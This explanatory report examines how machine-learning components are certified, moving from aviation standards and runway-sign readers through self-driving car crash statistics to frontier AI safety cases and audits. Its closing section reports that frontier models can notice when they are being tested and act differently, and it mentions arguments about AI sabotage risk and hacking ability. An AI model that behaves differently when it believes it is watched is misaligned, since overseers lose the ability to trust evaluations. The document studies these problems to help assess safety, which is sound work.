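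A condition that nobody listed will not appear as a gap. The sign study's four times of day were dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk, so a team that wanted the system to work at night would need to add a category. Such an omission is a new form of requirements flaw. In a project that ended in 2020, the aerospace research cooperative AVSI listed how to determine that training data is correct and complete as one of the basic questions of certification. The study's images also came from flight simulators, so tests on them can't show how well the system would read a real sign through a real lens when both are dirty.

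### Errors on images nobody has tested

EASA wants developers to give a numerical bound on how badly a network might perform on inputs it has not seen. A textbook bound shows why this is hard. Suppose that training picks one network out of *N* possible ones, using *n* independent examples. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is no more than

training error rate + √((ln *N* + ln 20) ÷ 2*n*).

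A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has *N* = 2^(32,000,000) possible versions, so ln *N* is about 22 million. With 100,000 examples, the square root in the bound is about 10.5, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds, but developers usually learn more by testing the finished network on images they kept out of training.

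The arithmetic is then the same as for failure-free hours. If the network reads *n* randomly chosen images without a mistake, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. For 100,000 images, that limit is 3 in 100,000. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the network could still misread about one image an hour. For comparison, a "major" failure condition, the kind that leads to level C, is allowed to occur only about once in 100,000 hours.

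One misread image need not cause a failure, because the system can wait until several images agree. But fog that spoils one image will probably spoil the next, so waiting may help much less than it seems to. The calculation also assumes that the test images resemble those the aircraft will encounter, the condition Ladkin set for all such statistics. EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, to find practical ways of meeting these objectives, and has published the final report by the consortium of Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

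Parnas's objection to testing was that a program's correct answer for one input does not guarantee a correct answer for a similar input. The raw output of most neural networks changes continuously with the input, so networks could be easier to test than ordinary programs if there were a limit on how steeply the output changes. Testers could then draw conclusions about inputs between the ones they tested. But the output can change so steeply that alterations to an image too small for a person to notice change the network's answer, which is why regulators ask for evidence of robustness to small disturbances.

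### Proofs about small networks

Mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including those that nobody tests. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero. A very small network of this kind might have one input, *x*, and the output

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 2).

To prove that *y* never exceeds 2, a solver considers which units are active:

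- If *x* is below 0, both units give zero, so *y* = 0.
- If *x* is between 0 and 2, only the left-hand unit is active, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 2.
- If *x* is above 2, both are active, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 2) = 2.

Three cases cover infinitely many inputs, but a network with 300 units may have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) patterns of active and inactive units. Solvers can rule out many patterns at once, but the work can still grow extremely fast as networks get larger.

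Katz and colleagues used this approach to prove exact safety properties of a network for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid each other. In 2023, engineers applied a similar solver to a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, an unintended behaviour that a test programme might have missed.

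According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), this kind of verification becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. The networks in the runway sign reader are far larger. Engineers also have to state the property they want to prove, and faster computers would not remove that obstacle. They can express "turn away from a close intruder" in distances and angles, but they cannot express "report every sign in the picture" in pixel values, for the same reason that they could not write the low-level requirements.

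### Second networks and simple monitors

For the level C version of the sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues ran two networks and added a simple conventional monitor, rather than trying to show that one network was good enough. If the networks disagree about the type of sign or its position, the monitor marks the output as invalid.

To compare positions, the monitor divides the area where the networks' two boxes overlap by the total area they cover. The developers set the minimum ratio at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. The average ratio in tests was 0.66, and a minimum at that value would have made the system unavailable about half the time. With the minimum at 0.32, the monitor would accept two boxes of the same size as agreeing even if one were shifted sideways by half its width, which gives a ratio of 0.33.

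This design relies on the two networks making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and networks might too. The team therefore used different network structures, programming languages and developers, and trained each network on images from a different flight simulator. These precautions are sensible, but both networks may still miss a sign hidden by heavy fog, which would leave the monitor with nothing to compare.

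The argument for level C also assumes that each network needs to meet only level D, because the other network and the monitor guard against its errors. EASA might not accept this. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the agency does not lower a learned component's level simply because it is part of a larger system.

A monitor offers stronger protection when it can recognise danger without having to do the network's task. Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Conventional software could measure the aircraft's distance from the centreline and apply the brakes if that distance grew too large. Developers could build this monitor to a high assurance level, and the aircraft's safety would depend mainly on it. Engineers call an arrangement "simplex" when a simple, trusted component takes over from a complicated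 one. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation told the panel covered by Evans that the company's learned components have to work within such guardrails, so that the aircraft can detect a failure, alert the pilot and return to a safe mode.

Collision avoidance allows an even tidier solution. One version of the collision avoidance system looks up its advice in a table too large for certified aircraft computers. A neural network can replace the table and use much less memory, but it gets some entries wrong. Werner and colleagues describe a "safety net" that corrects these errors. Because the table is finite, developers can compare the network with every entry and store the right answer wherever the two differ. This method needs a complete set of right answers, which does not exist for pictures of runways.

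*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature review that found no single method sufficient at all levels. Proofs, monitors and design restrictions each cover only some of what certification requires.

### The W-shaped process

Aircraft engineers often draw development as a V. They work down the left side from what the aircraft must do to detailed designs and code, then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. EASA and the standards committees add another V for learning, which turns the diagram into a W. For the sign reader, the work would run roughly as follows:

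1. Safety analysts set the assurance level, and engineers write requirements for the learned component and define its operational design domain.
2. The team collects and labels images, checks them against the data requirements, and divides them into sets for training, tuning and final testing.
3. Developers train the network.
4. They test it on images that it has not seen, and examine how it handles disturbances and unfamiliar conditions.
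5. Programmers turn the frozen network into software for the aircraft's computer, following DO-178C.
6. Testers check that the network performs on that computer as it did after training, and then test the whole system.

The check in step 6 matters because developers train networks on powerful machines with software that is unsuitable for an aircraft. Rounding a network's weights to save memory, for example, could change some of its answers. If the aircraft computer later changes, EASA's guidance also requires the developers to work out which evidence they must renew.

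EASA calls the new part of this work learning assurance, meaning planned steps that give confidence that errors in training a model from data have been found and corrected. Like DO-178B, it sets objectives and leaves the methods to the developer. Werner and colleagues see the lack of guidance on methods as a problem, because the objectives are new and companies have no established practice to follow.

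### Guidance first or cases first

EASA started with general guidance, publishing a roadmap in 2020 and then a series of concept papers that set out what it expected to require. It sorted AI systems by how much people remain involved, from assistance to advanced automation, and began with the kinds that leave a person in charge. It said it would initially accept only networks that developers had trained in advance on labelled examples, and no learned components at levels A or B. Companies could apply for approval before formal rules existed, and EASA has used the concept papers to set conditions for individual projects.

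The FAA prefers to learn from applications. Under its 2024 roadmap, it keeps existing procedures wherever they work and handles new questions in "issue papers", which record what the agency and a manufacturer have agreed for a particular project. It plans to start with low-risk functions and frozen models.

The agencies also emphasise different evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the planned international standard concentrates on how developers build a model instead of how well the finished model performs. The FAA wants to know:

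- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones;
- what it does inside and outside its operational design domain;
- how large its errors are likely to be, and how confident the developer is in that figure;
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data covers all valid inputs.

In 2005, critics of DO-178B wanted certification to depend on the finished system. The FAA has moved towards their position because measurements of the finished model make up a much larger share of the evidence for a neural network than they do for conventional software. Conventional software comes with requirements, design documents and readable code that an inspector can examine.

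AIA, the trade association of US aerospace manufacturers, wants regulators to recognise each other's findings and warns them against acting in isolation. Otherwise, a company might have to prepare evidence about its process for Europe and separate evidence about its product for the United States.

### The cruise-altitude adviser

Collins Aerospace gave the FAA a test case, its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilots. The company replaced a conventional algorithm that needed a lot of computing power with a small neural network. The pilots decide whether to follow the advice, so the function is level D.

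Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results in a white paper. The FAA and the company then agreed on a way to show that the network meets the regulations, and recorded it in an approved issue paper. Ford told the panel that this took more than a year of direct work with the FAA. Collins chose the function, which was not a new capability, to find out whether certification was possible at all.

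Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can accommodate machine learning if the supporting evidence is good. One of the three works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's view of its own project. The conclusion is fair for functions of this kind, but Collins had chosen an easy case. Level D does not include the objectives that networks cannot meet, and the old algorithm could supply a correct answer for any input the testers chose, a reference that does not exist for a network that recognises signs or obstacles.

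### ED-324 and the European rules in late 2026

In 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based standards organisation, set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. It has been writing a standard that EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reports that by August 2025 an SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, a public consultation had just opened in Europe, and the committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026.

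It missed that date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee expected to finish supporting material and a report on use cases by mid-2027.

The planned standard covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples, at levels C and D. Developers cannot use it if the hazard analysis calls for a higher level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there was no agreement on guidance for levels A and B. The committee intends to add other techniques in a second issue, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

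European rulemaking was also unfinished. EASA made its first formal proposal, a set of general requirements for trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March, and EASA had not published its responses as of September (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper. EASA says the draft adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit rules and logic, and advanced automation in which the human user may not be present. The exploratory guidance is therefore well ahead of the planned standard, which covers neither reinforcement learning nor the highest assurance levels.

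### A cautious start or a limit

Supporters of the current approach see similarities with how earlier technologies and standards developed. Evans describes a panel whose moderator had spent 20 years certifying new technology at the FAA. The moderator compared machine learning with glass cockpits, electronic flight controls and satellite navigation. Each was uncertain until somebody certified the first version. EASA has said it will revisit its restrictions as methods improve. DO-178 began as a loose set of best practices and took ten years to become the objectives of DO-178B.

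The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the first edition of DO-178 included critical software, whereas ED-324 leaves out levels A and B. RTCA published that edition less than two years after setting up its committee, and the AI committee has already taken seven. Some of the delay may come from having to satisfy two regulators and cover ground equipment as well as aircraft. But the DO-178 committee could write down what careful programmers already did, and developers of learned components for aircraft have much less established practice.

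There is also a reason to suspect a limit between levels C and B. In Rushby's account, confidence in level A software comes mostly from the chance that it has no dangerous faults at all. Developers of a network that reads images know that it will misread some of them, so they can't claim that it is perfect. They have to show that dangerous errors are rare enough, and the cost of doing that by testing rises steeply:

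| Highest level of harm | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time with 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (level C) | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | about 4 months |
| Hazardous (level B) | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | about 34 years |
| Catastrophic (level A) | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | about 3,400 years |

SAE International and EUROCAE explain the restriction as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Calculating how much testing would be required leads to the same limit. If the amount of testing is the real obstacle, a few years of good experience at level D will not remove it.

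The limit does not apply equally to every network. If a network replaces a known calculation or a finite table, developers can compare its outputs with the right answers, and if it is very small they may be able to prove the properties that matter. If a simple monitor can detect danger, the network's error rate matters less. Such systems could plausibly reach levels A and B with existing methods. A sign reader for an aircraft that taxis by itself is harder, because the monitor would need another source for the signs' locations. An airport map and satellite navigation could provide this, but the safety case would then depend largely on them.

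## Whether operating experience can be gathered quickly: self-driving cars

Self-driving cars, which depend on machine learning, might provide the record of failures that earlier safety-critical software lacked. They share the road with human drivers, who crash often enough to provide a standard of comparison. An operator can also run many identical cars at once, so experience accumulates much faster than it does with airliners.

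Cars have an easier target, too. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is

1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × 25 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour,

or about 270 times the rate that aviation allows for a single catastrophic failure condition.

### The miles needed

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The reasoning is the same as for flight software's three billion hours. For 95% confidence, a car exactly at the human rate must have only a 5% chance of driving all *n* miles without causing a death:

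(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

The figure applies only if nobody dies. If some people do, testers have to estimate the death rate, and they need about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes even more driving. The table gives the miles needed for each purpose, with 95% confidence. The figure in the last row also allows for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

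| What testers want to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. But injuries and crashes are common enough for developers to count within a few years, and once a company has released its cars, it can use every journey as evidence.

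### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. They now drive millions of miles a week, so they must have passed 275 million miles soon after.

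The company compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It takes the human rates from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers a shorter period, with about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 driverless Waymo crashes, including doubtful cases.

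| Study and type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| IIHS, serious enough to report to police | 203 | 64 | 68% | 60–75% |
| IIHS, non-fatal injury | 74 | 14 | 81% | 68–89% |

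The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals in those rows account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human crash rate as exact.

Reductions this large are very unlikely to be luck, and two groups found them using different methods. Better driving does not account for all of the reductions, however. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Empty cars can't explain the drop in airbag deployments, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

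### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers the mileage too small to show a statistically significant difference. It counts deaths in the "serious injury or worse" category, so Waymo's three crashes in that category may include fatal ones.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million Waymo miles they studied. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would have 1.1 fatal crashes on average and a one in three chance of having none. The clean record is therefore weak evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

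At the same human rate, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had been in three, its rate would appear to be half the human rate, but a fleet no safer than average would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The difference would be statistically convincing only if Waymo had been in at most one. The RAND figure of 275 million miles doesn't settle the matter either, because it applies only to a fleet with no deaths and uses a national rate that includes freeways.

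### Choosing the human driver

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. Much of the gap is probably because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives extra weight to busy districts, while the IIHS study uses police-reported crashes across the wider urban area.

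Waymo's rate in the city is 0.67 per million miles, which is 90% below its benchmark but would be only 47% below the other one. The second comparison would be unfair to Waymo, because Waymo's rate includes alleged injuries that people might never report to the police. Teoh and colleagues applied the stricter definition to both sides and found a 76% reduction, based on only five Waymo crashes. All three figures favour the driverless cars, but if a company's real advantage were smaller, the choice of benchmark could determine whether its cars looked safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

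The average human driver is also a modest standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so Waymo could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person.

US regulators require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files reports, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crashes.

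### New software and new cities

Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software. The company argues that dividing the miles would leave too few for each version, and that studies of automatic braking have grouped different manufacturers' products in the same way. Grouping is reasonable for measuring the service's record so far, but a passenger tomorrow will ride with the latest version, so Littlewood's cautious assessor would restart the count after every change.

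How much this matters depends on the type of crash. Suppose the fleet drives four million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes at the rates in Waymo's comparison, whereas Waymo's record so far suggests about three. If a new version lost most of Waymo's advantage over human drivers, the increase in crashes would show within a week or two. Serious injuries are rarer, so the fleet would have to drive for about three and a half weeks without one to give 95% confidence that the new version is no worse than human drivers. For deaths, the RAND figure implies about 16 months, and developers are unlikely to go that long without changing the software.

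New places cause a similar problem. The IIHS study found 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and about the same rate in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo says none of the cities in its comparison has appreciable snowfall, so its record there is poor evidence about winter driving in Minneapolis.

Statisticians have looked for a middle way between counting all the old miles and discarding them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, begin with the confidence that developers have before road testing. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than the human average. To be cautious, the method assumes that the remaining 10% of belief falls on a car just worse than average, which is the kind of unsafe car most likely to complete a long test without a death.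 After *n* miles without a death, the assessor can be confident that the car is at least as safe as average to a level of at least

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−1.08 × 10⁻⁸ × *n*)).

This approach reaches 95% confidence after about 69 million miles instead of 275 million. But an assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about 273 million miles, and one who starts with 10% needs about 476 million. In the mailing-list message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the initial confidence.

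For a new version or a new place, the assessor also has to judge how likely it is that the car is at least as safe as before. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the same car moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because weather and traffic data show fewer difficult situations. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter situations provide only as much evidence as about 120 failure-free summer ones, and each additional winter situation adds less.

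Software updates are harder, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave them to future work. Weather records can support the belief that summer is easier, but there is no equivalent record for a retrained network, which might improve on average while getting worse at recognising cyclists at night. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system without machine learning could stay the same across updates. If that system prevents most accidents, the overall failure rate may change little when the rest of the software changes. Most of the miles driven before an update would then still be relevant.

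Waymo relies on an approval process in which it assesses each new version with a safety case before release. It uses the crash record to check whether those assessments have been sound. A good record is evidence that the process works, just as Hoare thought that testing a product also tested the production line. But the record cannot show that the process will catch a kind of mistake that no earlier version contained.

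### Tempe and San Francisco

Two accidents show what developers can learn from a single failure. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

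Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. It had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking and relied on the safety driver, who was streaming a television programme on a phone. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision of its drivers, and Arizona's lack of oversight.

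Arizona suspended Uber's testing. When the company resumed tests elsewhere, it put two people in each car, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking system on. It sold its self-driving division in 2020. In 2021, the federal road safety regulator began requiring crash reports from all operators.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles alleged that Cruise had withheld video of the dragging.

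California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. It recalled its cars to change how the software responds after a collision. In 2024, it agreed to pay a federal penalty for incomplete crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service.

Both accidents led to specific improvements that a crash rate could not have suggested. Only an investigation could show, for example, that the car in San Francisco needed to check for a person underneath before it moved. Much of the rest was already known from earlier accidents. Uber had switched off an independent safeguard and relied on software and an inattentive person instead, much as AECL had removed the Therac-25's interlocks. Both self-driving programmes later closed, so the lessons were useful mainly to competitors, who could learn them only because investigators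 and regulators published their findings.

Investigators now look into self-driving car crashes even when no one dies. The National Transportation Safety Board has opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

### Crashes that fleets can learn from

Ordinary traffic injuries are frequent and each one harms few people, so a fleet can have enough of them to measure its safety without causing a disaster. They are also hard to hide, but turning the reports into usable data takes work. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents before reading them, and they consider this method unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president saying that the present system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

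The calculations also assume that crashes are independent, meaning that a crash in Phoenix does not make one in Los Angeles more likely. This is roughly true for most collisions, but a faulty update may reach every car in a fleet. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as another new source of crashes, and one attack might affect thousands of cars at once.

Experience with a failure like that has to be measured in years rather than miles. A million cars that share one piece of software can drive billions of miles in a year, but they provide only one year of evidence about failures that affect them all at once. Even if Waymo's service has had no such failure in its six years of public operation, the same 95% calculation shows only that such failures happen less often than about once every two years. Adding cars would not produce the evidence any sooner, and it would put more people at risk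 when a failure happened.

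## Whether developers of the most capable AI models can follow the same path

A driverless taxi does one job in a few cities, and everyone can recognise a crash. A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can draft a letter, write a program or work for hours as an "agent" that operates a computer by itself. Some researchers believe that frontier AI developers can still use the methods of safety-critical software, chiefly safety cases and independent audits. Others reply that these methods rely on conditions that frontier AI does not meet.

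### Borrowing the safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The DO-178C committee considered using safety cases for flight software but decided against it. Safety cases may suit frontier AI better than DO-178 does, because developers who cannot write detailed requirements for a model can still gather other evidence and use it to argue that the model is safe.

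In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a general-purpose model. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues then worked out the part on cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They explain that a developer can argue that a model lacks the ability to do harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would reliably behave well despite having that ability. In 2024, developers relied largely on the first argument.

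In 2025, Anthropic published a written argument that its Claude models from that summer posed no significant risk of "sabotage", by which it meant autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe.

Goemans and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet write a safety case covering all of a frontier model's risks, and they warn that parts of their template could prove false. But they expect even an imperfect case to make developers reason more carefully and to show outsiders exactly where they disagree.

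### From a broad claim to a test score

The template starts with a claim that nobody can test directly and works down to claims that somebody can:

1. The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer divides this into two claims, one about known kinds of attack and one about novel kinds.
3. For known kinds, experts describe who might attack, how and what. In one example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The experts choose the easiest scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those probably can't help with harder ones.
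4. Testers pick tasks to stand in for the real attack, such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into practice systems.
5. They run the tasks in several ways, for example with the model working alone and with people using its help.
6. The evidence is a score. If the model does no better than a "cybersecurity apprentice", it has not lifted the attacker to a higher level of skill.

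Each step depends on an assumption, which the template records as a side-claim. Step 4, for example, depends on the exercises resembling real targets. The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence.

Nobody can design a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. To support the claim about novel attacks, the developer instead has to show that it will watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and respond in time.

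Goemans and colleagues wrote this argument for models with limited hacking skills. By July 2026, Anthropic's models had gained access to real systems during tests, so developers of the strongest models could hardly argue any more that their models lacked those skills. They would have to argue instead that safeguards would prevent harm or that the model would behave well, and researchers understand those arguments less well.

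### How much confidence the argument deserves

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) expanded the part about novel attacks and tried to quantify confidence in it. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield developed. In their hypothetical fragment, a developer claims that it can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three supporting claims have to be true, and the researchers gave each an illustrative probability.

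| Supporting claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 |
| The company takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 |

If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43.

The fragment also has four side-claims, including that each step follows the last without delay. Doubts about these reduce the confidence to about 0.2. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of all the doubts from 1. Here the sum is more than 1, so this method gives no confidence.

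Barrett and colleagues then asked how sure the developer would have to be of each of the seven parts to have 95% confidence in the whole:

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.993.

A complete safety case is much larger than this fragment. With 100 such parts, 99.3% confidence in each would give less than 50% overall.

These figures are low partly because of the method. Breaking a claim into smaller steps lowers the overall figure even when it makes the case more thorough. Two separate lines of evidence for the same claim could raise that figure, but the simple calculation does not account for them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers only to compare arguments or find weak points. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

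They proposed having language models estimate the probabilities in place of experts, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But models trained on similar data could share blind spots, much as separately written programs can contain the same mistakes.

A harder problem, regardless of the arithmetic, is estimating the harm from attacks that nobody has foreseen. Assurance 2.0 requires assessors to estimate the risk from any doubt they cannot remove, including doubt that monitoring would notice a new kind of attack. The experts who licensed Sizewell B also relied on judgment, but they knew what the reactor needed protection from.

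### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues think that published safety cases for frontier AI start too late. Developers train a model, test it and then argue that it is safe because they found nothing alarming. Makers of aircraft engines test for bird strikes, but their safety cases also depend on design decisions made throughout the project. For a frontier model, comparable decisions might include changing the training to limit what the model knows about weapons, or rejecting a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

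They also criticise inconsistent definitions of a hazard. One influential proposal covers only harm on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, which leaves it unclear when a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard. They object that the cyber template supports its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. A case with gaps like these can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms what the developer already believed, as happened in Britain with the Nimrod aircraft.

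The critics propose using more of the established methods, including hazard logs and arguments that cover a model from early development until it leaves service. Their criticism therefore supports the view that frontier AI can follow the path of safety-critical software, but it implies that developers have so far adopted the format of those methods more than the practice.

### Auditing the whole company

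How far a safety case can be trusted depends partly on who checks it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information verify developers' claims. The audits would cover the company as well as its models, because a model can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they know the practical problems but may also benefit from demand for audits.

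The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level means that auditors depend less on the company's word, whereas a higher level under DO-178 means that failure would do more harm. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the researchers recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

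An audit finding would lapse when its assumptions no longer held, for example after the model changed. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Illinois has made part of this idea law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, large frontier developers there will need annual independent audits from 2028.

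### What flight software had that frontier AI lacks

Hazard analysis starts with a machine and its surroundings. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot needs limits on how hard it can press against a frail person. In a factory, the best protection may be a way to disable it before maintenance staff come near. An analyst who knows only the robot's abilities cannot tell which protection matters. Most safety work on frontier models examines abilities without a particular use in mind.

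Car makers sometimes analyse a part before they know where it will go. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, which engineers could install in only a few arrangements. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses. One solution is for developers to supply a safety case for the model, which a hospital or bank could build into the safety case for its own system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that customers would benefit from such a safety case, but that frontier developers do not provide one.

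A model's abilities are also uncertain. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers design an aircraft's functions in advance, whereas developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training it. A customer's system may also change without warning when the developer updates the underlying model. Lee and colleagues still favour safety cases, but want developers to update them continually.

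Frontier models also change much faster than airliners. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine assessments that the nonprofit evaluator made in 2025 alone. As with self-driving cars, heavy use reveals little about a fault that affects every copy at once. Six months without such a failure shows only, with 95% confidence, that such failures happen less than about six times a year, and by then a successor may have replaced the model.

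Tests may also be a poor guide to behaviour in use. A reactor's shutdown program responds to the same inputs in the same way whether or not it is being tested. A frontier model, however, may detect signs that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI found that this awareness affects behaviour. If a model can tell a test from real use, the tests do not meet Ladkin's condition that they match future use, and running more tests of the same kind does not solve the problem.

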